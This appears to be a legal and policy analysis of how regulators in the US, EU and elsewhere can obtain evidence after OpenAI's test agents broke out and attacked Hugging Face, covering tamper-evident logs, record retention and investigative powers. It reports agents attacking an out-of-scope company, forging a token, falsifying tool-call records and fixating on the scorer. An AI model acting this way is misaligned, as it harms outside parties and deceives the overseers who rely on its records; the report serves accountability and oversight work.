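SHA-256, a widely used method of computing hashes, gives "hello" a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" a hash beginning 185f8db3. A developer can also chain the hashes in a log so that each hash depends on the entry before it.

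A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a log records how many megabytes an agent sent in each of three transfers. The first code is 1 × 31 plus the first figure. Each later code is the remainder when 31 times the previous code, plus the new figure, is divided by 1,009. An intruder then changes the second figure from 45 to 0.

| Entry | Original figure | Original code | Altered figure | Recomputed code |
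|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 151 | 120 | 151 |
| 2 | 45 | 690 | 0 | 645 |
| 3 | 300 | 501 | 300 | 115 |

The last code changes from 501 to 115 even though the intruder did not touch the third entry. An investigator who has only the number 501 can therefore tell that someone altered the log. The toy formula is easy to defeat, because a figure of 1,054 in the second entry would give the same codes as 45. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match with SHA-256.

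An intruder who controls the whole log can still recompute every later hash, so the developer has to send the latest hash outside the company at regular intervals. An independent timestamping service can sign the hash and the time without seeing the log itself. The signature proves that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that its entries were true or complete. The date of the first hash also matters. A hash of the message board from July 20 could prove that nobody had changed the copy since then, but would not reveal what agents had done to the board the day before.

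Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. The party offering the copy may then not need to call that person as a witness. To compare hashes, the regulator needs the original files. Alabama's subpoena asks for documents as page images with extracted text, which suits letters and emails. But a transcript of a million tokens would fill about 1,500 pages, and the hash of a page image does not match that of the original log.

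### How Hugging Face's records matched OpenAI's

Hugging Face's investigation produced a large body of evidence without OpenAI choosing what to include. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure described a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company recovered agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and compared them with logs from its own systems.

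Investigators should weigh these sources differently. The agents had full control of the outside machine and could have altered its logs. They also gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so investigators would want to know which of the company's logs the agents could not alter. If an action appears both in one of those logs and in the logs from the outside machine, it is much more likely to have happened as recorded.

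On July 16, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. On July 20, three matches connected the two companies' investigations: the stolen credentials, the name of OpenAI's package server and the Organization 1 account.

The matching credentials suggest a connection, but agents had found many credentials exposed on the web, where another attacker might have found them too. The server name is better evidence because it belonged to a machine inside OpenAI's research network. The third link is the account, which agents had used to store material from the attack. Together, the three links make a coincidence unlikely. But OpenAI might never have found the credentials if its responders had deleted the files from Organization 1 without saving them.

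Companies can make this kind of comparison without revealing secrets to each other. Each can hash the stolen credentials it knows about and send only the hashes. This is safe for long random credentials but not for short passwords, which someone could discover by hashing likely guesses.

Comparing records from different sources can also expose gaps. The first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction dates from 02:28 UTC on July 9. In OpenAI's chronology, agents shared a method for exploiting the outside machine at 03:32 and first ran code on it at 08:30. Hugging Face's earlier entries may be ordinary requests to that machine's application, which did not require a login. If they are not, OpenAI's chronology omits the start of this part of the attack.

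Other companies probably have useful records. Modal hosted the outside machine, Organization 1 hosted the agents' files, and several web services relayed their requests. These companies may delete their logs within weeks, and have little reason to keep them if they do not know they were involved. The states addressed their notice only to OpenAI. A regulator should send these companies short notices on the same day it sends one to the developer, naming the accounts, addresses and times to search for.

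### What the law requires developers to keep

The duty to preserve records does not help if a developer deleted them before anyone expected a lawsuit. Agents left their first message on OpenAI's package server ten weeks before OpenAI linked the agents to the breach. The records from those weeks would survive only if OpenAI routinely kept such records.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping timestamped activity logs, exact versions and settings, and information about each tool. The main AI laws now in force require much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act has no general rule on keeping agents' logs.

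The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation, including test results, and to document serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice under the Act sets a minimum of five years for keeping records of those incidents. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the internal research model. The Act's explicit rule on keeping logs for at least six months applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and has not yet taken effect.

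Six months would be too short a minimum for keeping records. The first attempt OpenAI describes to reach the internet through the package server was on May 8, so a six-month rule would have let the company delete that record on November 8. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served a subpoena on the company. By then the states' notice should have stopped any deletion, but if an incident took longer to discover, notice might come too late. Keeping records for at least two years from any research run in which an agent has tools would leave a more reasonable margin.

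### Cost and privacy

Text is cheap to store, so developers would have a weak argument if they objected that they produce too much of it to keep. A transcript of five million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes, so 30,000 of them would need 600 gigabytes, which costs less than $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices. OpenAI evidently keeps a lot of data already, since its own investigation covered millions of past runs.

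The objection is stronger for copies of disks and memory. At 10 gigabytes a run, 30,000 runs would need 300 terabytes, which would cost about $7,000 a month to store. A sensible rule would require developers to keep transcripts and settings for every run, but full copies only for incidents and a random sample of other runs. Good records also save money later. OpenAI told METR that it could not feasibly reconstruct the time of every action, but recording the times as the actions happened would have cost almost nothing.

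Privacy is a stronger objection where the public uses a product. People tell chatbots about their health and their families, and European data protection law allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it. Developers could therefore keep users' conversations for a short time by default, and after an incident keep only those from the accounts and dates involved for longer. Internal tests like the July runs have no users, so developers can keep records of them for longer.

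The agents took private data and code from Hugging Face, so a complete copy of the July records includes the stolen files. OpenAI could keep one encrypted original, log everyone who opens it, and give its investigators a working copy in which a hash replaces each stolen file. Hugging Face could then match the hashes against its own files to confirm which ones the agents took, without OpenAI's investigators having to read them.

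Investigators can spread the data further if they send the records to an outside AI service for analysis. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials or the attack data outside the company.

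## Powers to demand evidence in the United States

If a developer refuses to hand over its records of an incident, a US investigator needs a legal power to compel it. Congress has not created one specifically for AI incidents, so the officials investigating OpenAI have had to rely on older powers, mostly from consumer protection law.

### Requests, demands, warrants and inspections

| Instrument | Who may issue it | What it reaches | Enforcement |
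|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Anyone, including a single member of Congress | Whatever the developer chooses to give | None, although lying to a federal investigation can be a crime |
| Preservation notice | Anyone with a possible claim, such as the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August | Records the developer already holds, which it keeps but does not hand over | A court may penalise the loss of evidence if a lawsuit follows |
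| Compulsory demand | An agency, attorney general, grand jury or congressional committee with a legal power to issue one | Documents, answers and testimony, and sometimes objects | Usually a court order, then penalties for contempt |
| Search warrant | A judge, at the request of law enforcement | Named items at a named place | Officers enter and take or copy the items |
| Power of inspection | An agency whose statute grants one | Premises, equipment and work in progress | A warrant or court order if the company refuses entry |

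A warrant lets investigators copy whole disks and examine them later, so they don't have to rely on the developer to search for relevant records. To get one, they must show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. Under the main federal computer crime law, breaking into a computer is generally a crime only if somebody does it knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Before July 20, the intruder could have been any hacker, so a warrant would have been fairly easy to justify. Once OpenAI had identified the intruder as its own agents, prosecutors would have needed grounds to suspect a person, such as someone who knew of the attack and let it continue, or who destroyed records afterwards.

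No US agency has an inspection power written for AI models, though such powers are common in older industries. For example, federal workplace safety officials can inspect a factory, and the National Transportation Safety Board can examine and test parts of a crashed aircraft.

### The FTC's civil investigative demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Before bringing a case, it can use section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act to send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have relevant material. A demand can require any of the following:

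- Documents, which the Act defines to include logs, electronic files and other data stored in any medium.
- Tangible things, such as a server or a disk.
- Written reports, or answers to questions.
- Oral testimony under oath.

The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it, and describe the material clearly enough for the recipient to know what to produce. Staff cannot issue a demand on their own, because a commissioner must sign it under a Commission resolution.

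Someone at the company must swear that it has produced every document the demand covers. This gives the company a good reason to check its search before signing, though the search may still be incomplete. METR had no such assurance about the transcripts that OpenAI first selected for it.

A company that objects must first discuss the demand with FTC staff. It can then petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of service, or by the deadline for producing the material if that comes sooner. The FTC publishes these petitions and its rulings on them. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC cannot fine it and has to ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt, and the judge can fine the company until it complies.

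Section 20 of the FTC Act does not clearly let the FTC require a company to run a model. The FTC might argue that the results of a new experiment are a "written report". The company would reply that the Act covers only information it already has, which excludes the results of an experiment nobody has done. The company's reading fits the text better, because the Act refers to people who "may have any information" about a violation.

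Section 20 also does not allow the FTC to send inspectors to watch a developer's systems at work. It provides for inspection only of the material that the demand describes. Another section of the Act lets the FTC examine and copy a company's documents, but in consumer protection cases Congress requires it to use civil investigative demands instead.

The FTC's best way to get access to a model is to demand a copy of it. Weights are electronic files, and the FTC's rules let it demand material for testing as well as for inspection and copying. With the weights, the harness code and the environment files, staff could in principle run the trials themselves. They would need a great deal of computing power and a very secure facility, and the developer would almost certainly challenge the demand. A more realistic outcome is an agreement to let FTC staff supervise tests at the developer. The developer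 would have more reason to agree if it would otherwise have to fight in court to avoid handing over its weights.

### The October demands

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), and asks for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. If the FTC served them the same day, the deadline for a petition was no later than November 3, unless staff extended it.

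On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Witnesses under a civil investigative demand testify to the FTC's own investigators, so CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* appears to be wrong in suggesting that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. As of November 4 the FTC had brought no case against either company, and neither the FTC nor the companies appear to have disclosed what the demands produced.

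The investigation's legal basis is consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC wants marketing materials and privacy policies because it can compare a company's promises about safety with its internal records. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face's users had no way to protect themselves from a test at another company. The agents took credentials and some private data, but it is less clear how much injury this caused.

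Unfairness does not require intent, so the FTC may not have to argue about the agents' motives. Infobae reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that a review of logs showed AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own. That is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face transcripts, in which agents recognised that the company was out of scope and attacked it anyway. But if OpenAI ran a dangerous test without reasonable precautions, the practice could be unfair whichever account is correct.

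The theory supports demands for evidence about products better than demands for evidence about research. OpenAI did not sell its internal research model, so the FTC has few advertisements to compare with the model's behaviour. To obtain training records, the FTC would have to explain how they relate to a practice that injured consumers. It could reasonably argue that rewarding agents for breaking rules made such an injury more likely. Even a successful case might not explain the cause of the attack, because the FTC could prove that OpenAI's precautions were poor without finding out why the agents focused so heavily on the scorer.

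### What METR could be made to provide

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30 that the investigation also covered METR, the non-profit that had studied the Hugging Face incident. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC planned to send demands to third parties later. By early November, there was no public sign that METR had received one.

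METR's non-profit status would probably not protect it, because section 20 covers any person or organisation that may have relevant information, whether or not the FTC could sue it. A promise of confidentiality to OpenAI would not normally excuse METR from answering. The FTC could demand METR's private report to OpenAI, which contains reasoning that the public version leaves out. It could also demand METR's drafts, notes and correspondence, which would show what METR asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR may hold few of the transcripts, since it did much of its work at OpenAI's offices.

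The FTC could learn more from individuals. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the employees mishandled sensitive information. One of them had been OpenAI's point of contact for METR and Redwood Research. A person in that position could testify about which records existed and which of them the outside investigators never received.

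If a developer expects a regulator to obtain everything it shows an evaluator such as METR, it may show the evaluator less next time. The FTC could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI for the original records and asking METR only for material that OpenAI does not have.

### Subpoenas from California and Alabama

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and announced it the next day (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said the subpoena contained "additional questions", which suggests that his office had already asked the company some. He described the inquiry as covering cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models, which is broader than the Hugging Face attack. In his view, developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks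 "during model testing and development" as well as after release. If a court agrees, OpenAI could not avoid liability merely because it never released the internal research model.

The announcement does not name the statute behind the subpoena. It is probably the part of California's Government Code that lets the head of a state department demand documents, objects and testimony and submit written questions during an investigation. If a company refuses, the department can ask a state court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

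OpenAI seems to have provided some information. The complaint in California's later lawsuit reportedly cites OpenAI's admission of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents, most of which it had not made public. It is not clear whether that number came from OpenAI's response to the subpoena or from its earlier answers. The admission is the best available evidence that officials have learned something by questioning a developer that the developer had not published voluntarily.

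The lawsuit also gives California a stronger power than its subpoena did. In both state and federal courts, one party to a lawsuit can ask to enter the other's property and inspect, test or sample an object or "operation" there. Lawyers have used this power to inspect factories and machinery, and a model running on a developer's computers could plausibly count too. The developer can object and the judge can set conditions, so a supervised re-run of the model is possible but far from certain. A state also has to sue before it can use this power to find out what happened.

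Alabama has published its subpoena, which makes 16 requests under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The investigation concerns whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke that law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The requests cover everyone involved in the July tests, every system the agents used, any employee who raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and all harm to others. Alabama also requests documents on any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no limit on dates. The subpoena defines the July intrusion broadly enough to include the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems, which METR's terms excluded.

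None of the 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's subpoena asks OpenAI to run anything. The seventh asks for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model. Read literally, that might include the model's weights, because the subpoena defines a document by reference to a federal rule that counts numbers "set down in any form" as writing, and weights are numbers. But the subpoena requires documents to be produced as page images. At 500 numbers a page, a model with a trillion weights would fill two billion pages, so the Attorney General evidently did not have weights in mind.

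The request for "All Documents" about the testing also covers tens of thousands of agent runs, most of which had nothing to do with Hugging Face. OpenAI could object to the burden, but Alabama could reduce it by first asking for a list of the runs.

### Senator Hawley's letter

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an inquiry. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the letter contains 16 questions and sets a deadline of October 1. Hawley called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after signs of trouble "reckless".

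MeriTalk (2026) gives the fullest account of Hawley's questions. He asks OpenAI to describe the test environment, explain how the agents reached the internet, name every model involved and supply a timeline with exact times. He also asks why OpenAI continued the evaluations, why it limited the outside investigators' access, and what happened in the later attack on its own systems. He requests documents including source code, logs, incident records, staff communications and the agreements with the outside investigators. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also asks about every earlier case in which OpenAI's agents compromised a test environment or an outside system.

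Several of these questions concern what OpenAI's staff knew, which METR agreed not to investigate. But a letter from a chairman is a request, even when it announces an investigation and sets a deadline, so OpenAI may answer part of it or none of it. If it does answer, a deliberate falsehood could be a crime, because the federal law on false statements covers congressional investigations.

A Senate committee must authorise a subpoena under its rules, which usually require either a vote or the agreement of the senior member of the other party. If the company refuses to comply, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, or refer the matter for prosecution to the Justice Department, which can decline to prosecute. Either step requires more political support than one senator can supply.

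No reply to Hawley appears to have become public by early November. When the inquiry opened, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's "extensive investigation" and report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Democratic senators had also written to Altman. Chris Van Hollen asked him to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess OpenAI's models, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected to reported limits on independent auditing.

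An earlier letter from House members shows how such requests can fail. Members led by Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI on August 10 for the incident logs by August 24. OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the response "insufficient" and said the company had not released the logs, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI provided some of them. The members had no means to compel OpenAI to release any logs it withheld.

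### What the state AI laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

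| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results | No; no reported injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No; nothing reported on that scale |
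| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

OpenAI's loss of control over about 700 agents that attacked another company is therefore not enough for the attack to qualify. Only the fourth category might apply, and whether it does depends on details of the transcripts.

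There is a good case that it applies. Agents sent OpenAI's package server a forged token, stored their own image under a trusted name and, in some runs, falsified records of their tool calls. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on an assigned program, not deception of OpenAI. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could foreseeably cause harm on the scale in the table.

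OpenAI could respond that the falsified tool calls were small experiments aimed at the scorer and did not affect the logs its monitors read. It could also argue that an attack on a company that hosts models and datasets does not show a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's argument seems slightly better, since the same skills would work against a more dangerous target. But the developer initially decides whether to report, and a cautious lawyer could defend not reporting.

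The deadline is uncertain for the same reason. If the fifteen days began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the deadline was August 4. It was later if OpenAI discovered the deception only when somebody read the transcripts closely. A definition based on what the model did to others, such as gaining unauthorised access to an outside system, would be much easier to apply.

An incident report under SB 53 contains little evidence. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a reportable incident, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model, but does not have to attach logs. The Act does not create a right to inspect or require outside audits, although a large developer must disclose the extent to which it uses outside evaluators.

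The Act's rules on safety frameworks may be more useful to an investigator. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers its response to safety incidents and the risks of using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A regulator could check whether the June 27 advice to let the run continue and the July 7 decision to restart testing followed OpenAI's framework. The state would still need to use its ordinary subpoena power to obtain the messages behind the advice and the decision.

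New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply in July. Under the Act, developers must report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its final definition of an incident closely follows California's, so the same argument about deception would apply to the Hugging Face attack.

An earlier version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered the attack more easily. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave clear evidence of a greater risk of severe harm. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, which an investigator would need to re-run the July tests.

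Illinois's SB 315 covers independent audits as well as incident reports. An audit would be unlikely to explain a particular attack, but the auditor's working papers could show what the developer knew about a weakness before an incident, and someone outside the company would hold them. If Illinois regulators also look for physical injury or deception rather than loss of control alone, whether an event like the July attack has to be reported there would depend on the same question as in California.

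### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson of the FTC and two other officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems.

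The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Infobae describes this warning as an order to report safety incidents immediately. The Force probably has no legal power to give such an order. Trump's announcement did not specify the Force's authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and Stan reports that the Force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A president can create a task force to coordinate agencies, but generally needs an act of Congress to impose reporting duties on private companies or to punish them for refusing.

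The Force can still draw on the existing powers of its members' agencies. Ferguson can propose an FTC demand, but the demand must follow the Commission's procedure and concern a possible breach of the laws the FTC enforces. The Defense Department can write reporting duties into its contracts with AI companies. Companies may also comply just to stay on good terms with the White House. A company that reports for this reason may report an incident promptly, but it can still choose what to include.

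The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence, goes further. It lets the government demand records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when needed to administer the Act. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to require reports on the training of very large AI models, in an order that Trump revoked in 2025. Congress must periodically renew most of the Act, so the government would have to check that the power was in force. It would also have to explain how an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack served the Act's defence purposes. The Force has not announced any plan to use the Act.

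### Where the powers run out

US investigators are best equipped to obtain existing records and testimony. The FTC and the states can demand transcripts, prompts, harness code and staff messages, although each demand has to fit a law about something other than AI safety. Investigators are much less able to make a developer test a model, which is the only way to answer some questions about the cause of an incident. This limitation matters most for the internal research model, which OpenAI has restricted access to.

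The table assumes that the developer has no valid claim of privilege and that the demand is not too broad.

| Evidence | Letter from a legislator | FTC demand or state subpoena | Search warrant | SB 53 incident report | Discovery in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and logs | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, with probable cause | Brief description only | Yes |
| Prompts, harness code and scorer | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, with probable cause | No | Yes |
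| Staff messages and incident tickets | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, with probable cause | No | Yes |
| What staff remember | Voluntary | Yes, through testimony | No | No | Yes, through testimony |
| Records of victims and outside services | Voluntary | Yes, with a demand to each | Yes, with a warrant for each | No | Yes, usually by subpoena |
| Training records | Voluntary | Yes, if relevant to a possible violation | Yes, if evidence of a crime | No | Yes, if relevant to the claims |
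| Copy of the model weights | Voluntary | Arguable | Possible | No | Arguable; judge may set terms |
| New test of the model by the developer | Voluntary | No clear power | No | No | Possible, by court order |
| Entry to watch systems at work | Voluntary | No | No; entry only to search and seize | No | Possible, by court order |

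## Powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

US investigators have no clear power to make a developer test its model, but the European Commission can demand access to a model and run the tests itself. The Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its powers to investigate and fine them began on August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. These powers may not apply to the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had never released it.

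### How an EU inquiry proceeds

An investigation would normally start with the developer's own report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic does.

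| What the model caused, or probably caused | First report due after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

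The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also asks for an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template, such a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

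The code covers cyberattacks more broadly than the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The Hugging Face attack would meet that definition only through its effects, for example if the theft of private data broke data protection law. The code gave OpenAI until July 25 to report, five days after it linked its agents to the breach. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on July 21, so it told the Commission before the deadline, although the officials did not describe what they received as a formal report.

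After that, the Commission can take these steps.

| Step | What the developer has to do | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Nothing compulsory | Before any request for information, access or corrective measures |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Supply documents and answers | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Give access to the model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
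| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | When necessary; measures to reduce a systemic risk require an evaluation first |
| Fine (Article 101) | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

The Commission can skip the dialogue, and it can use its powers to investigate before it opens formal proceedings.

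### Documents and answers

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This can include transcripts, harness code and staff messages, provided the Commission can connect them to a duty under the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If OpenAI had answered such a request with the transcripts it first gave METR, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, it would have risked a fine for an incomplete answer.

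Article 91 applies only to the developer, so Hugging Face, JFrog and the services that relayed the agents' traffic could refuse to help. The Anthropic inquiry has the same gap. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that Claude reached the real internet because of a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular. The Commission can demand Anthropic's correspondence with Irregular but not the logs that only Irregular holds. It also can't use these articles to search a company's offices, as it can in competition cases, or to summon staff to testify.

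### Access to the model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model to check compliance, but only if the developer's information is insufficient. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first asking the developer for information. A formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. Before either kind of evaluation, the Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

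The European Commission adopted the detailed procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20, the day OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack. Article 92 mentions source code, but under the regulation a decision requesting access can also cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. That is enough access for investigators to re-run the decisive steps of an incident.

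The developer must also remove any technical or other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. METR had to negotiate with OpenAI over constraints of this kind. The access can include everything that the developer's own employees have. The regulation gives employee access only as an example, so the access could extend to OpenAI's internal research model even if no employee can run it.

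The Commission can require the developer to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot learn which behaviours are being tested. Disabling this logging also removes the only record outside the Commission's control, so the evaluators should keep their own log and deposit its hashes with a third party in case the developer disputes the results.

The Commission can appoint experts to run the evaluation on its behalf, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR worked under an agreement with OpenAI in August 2026 and used free credits from the company, so the Commission would have to weigh both facts before appointing METR to the same case. The developer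 can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

### Measures and penalties

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request made under Article 93. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

A developer can also offer commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If it accepted a promise from OpenAI of better monitoring and stricter sandboxes before anyone had established why the company's agents attacked, it would have little reason to find out. The Commission can reopen proceedings if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, but it may never discover the problem without the evidence it did not collect. It should therefore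 obtain the records and finish any tests before it accepts commitments.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information restarts that period, usually up to a limit of ten years.

The duties on these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine did not apply until August 2026, after the attack. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish a failure that was over by July. The Commission would have a stronger case about a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that still ignored the chance of agents escaping from tests. It could also fine OpenAI for a misleading answer to a later request, even if it couldn't punish the July failure.

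### Do the powers reach a research model?

Article 2 lists what the Act excludes, and Article 3 excludes more through its definition of a general-purpose model. The two models in the Hugging Face attack are in very different positions under these provisions.

| Provision | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development | Uncertain; depends on OpenAI's plans for the model | Does not exclude it, since OpenAI built it to sell |
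| Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service | Probably excludes the July tests | Does not exclude tests after its release in the EU |
| Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market | Probably leaves it out | Does not leave it out after release |

OpenAI's case for excluding the internal research model from the Act is that the model had never been on the market and the agents were taking a test. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, applies the research exclusion even to research aimed at a product. EU courts also expect a penalty to have a clear basis in law, so ambiguity in the text favours the company.

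A Commission official has offered a different reading. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This makes practical sense, since there is less reason to exempt laboratory work once it harms outsiders. But Article 2(8) does not end the exclusion when a model escapes.

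The closest wording is an exception that keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions this exception but reports that experts still doubt the Act applies. The definition of such testing supports their doubts. It covers temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. OpenAI was trying to run a closed test and did not choose Hugging Face as a place to gather data.

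Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The word "development" would add very little if the duty began only at release. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even though it exempts some other models that companies use only internally. OpenAI could answer that "development" refers to the earlier stages of models that do reach the market, and that a recital cannot override an article.

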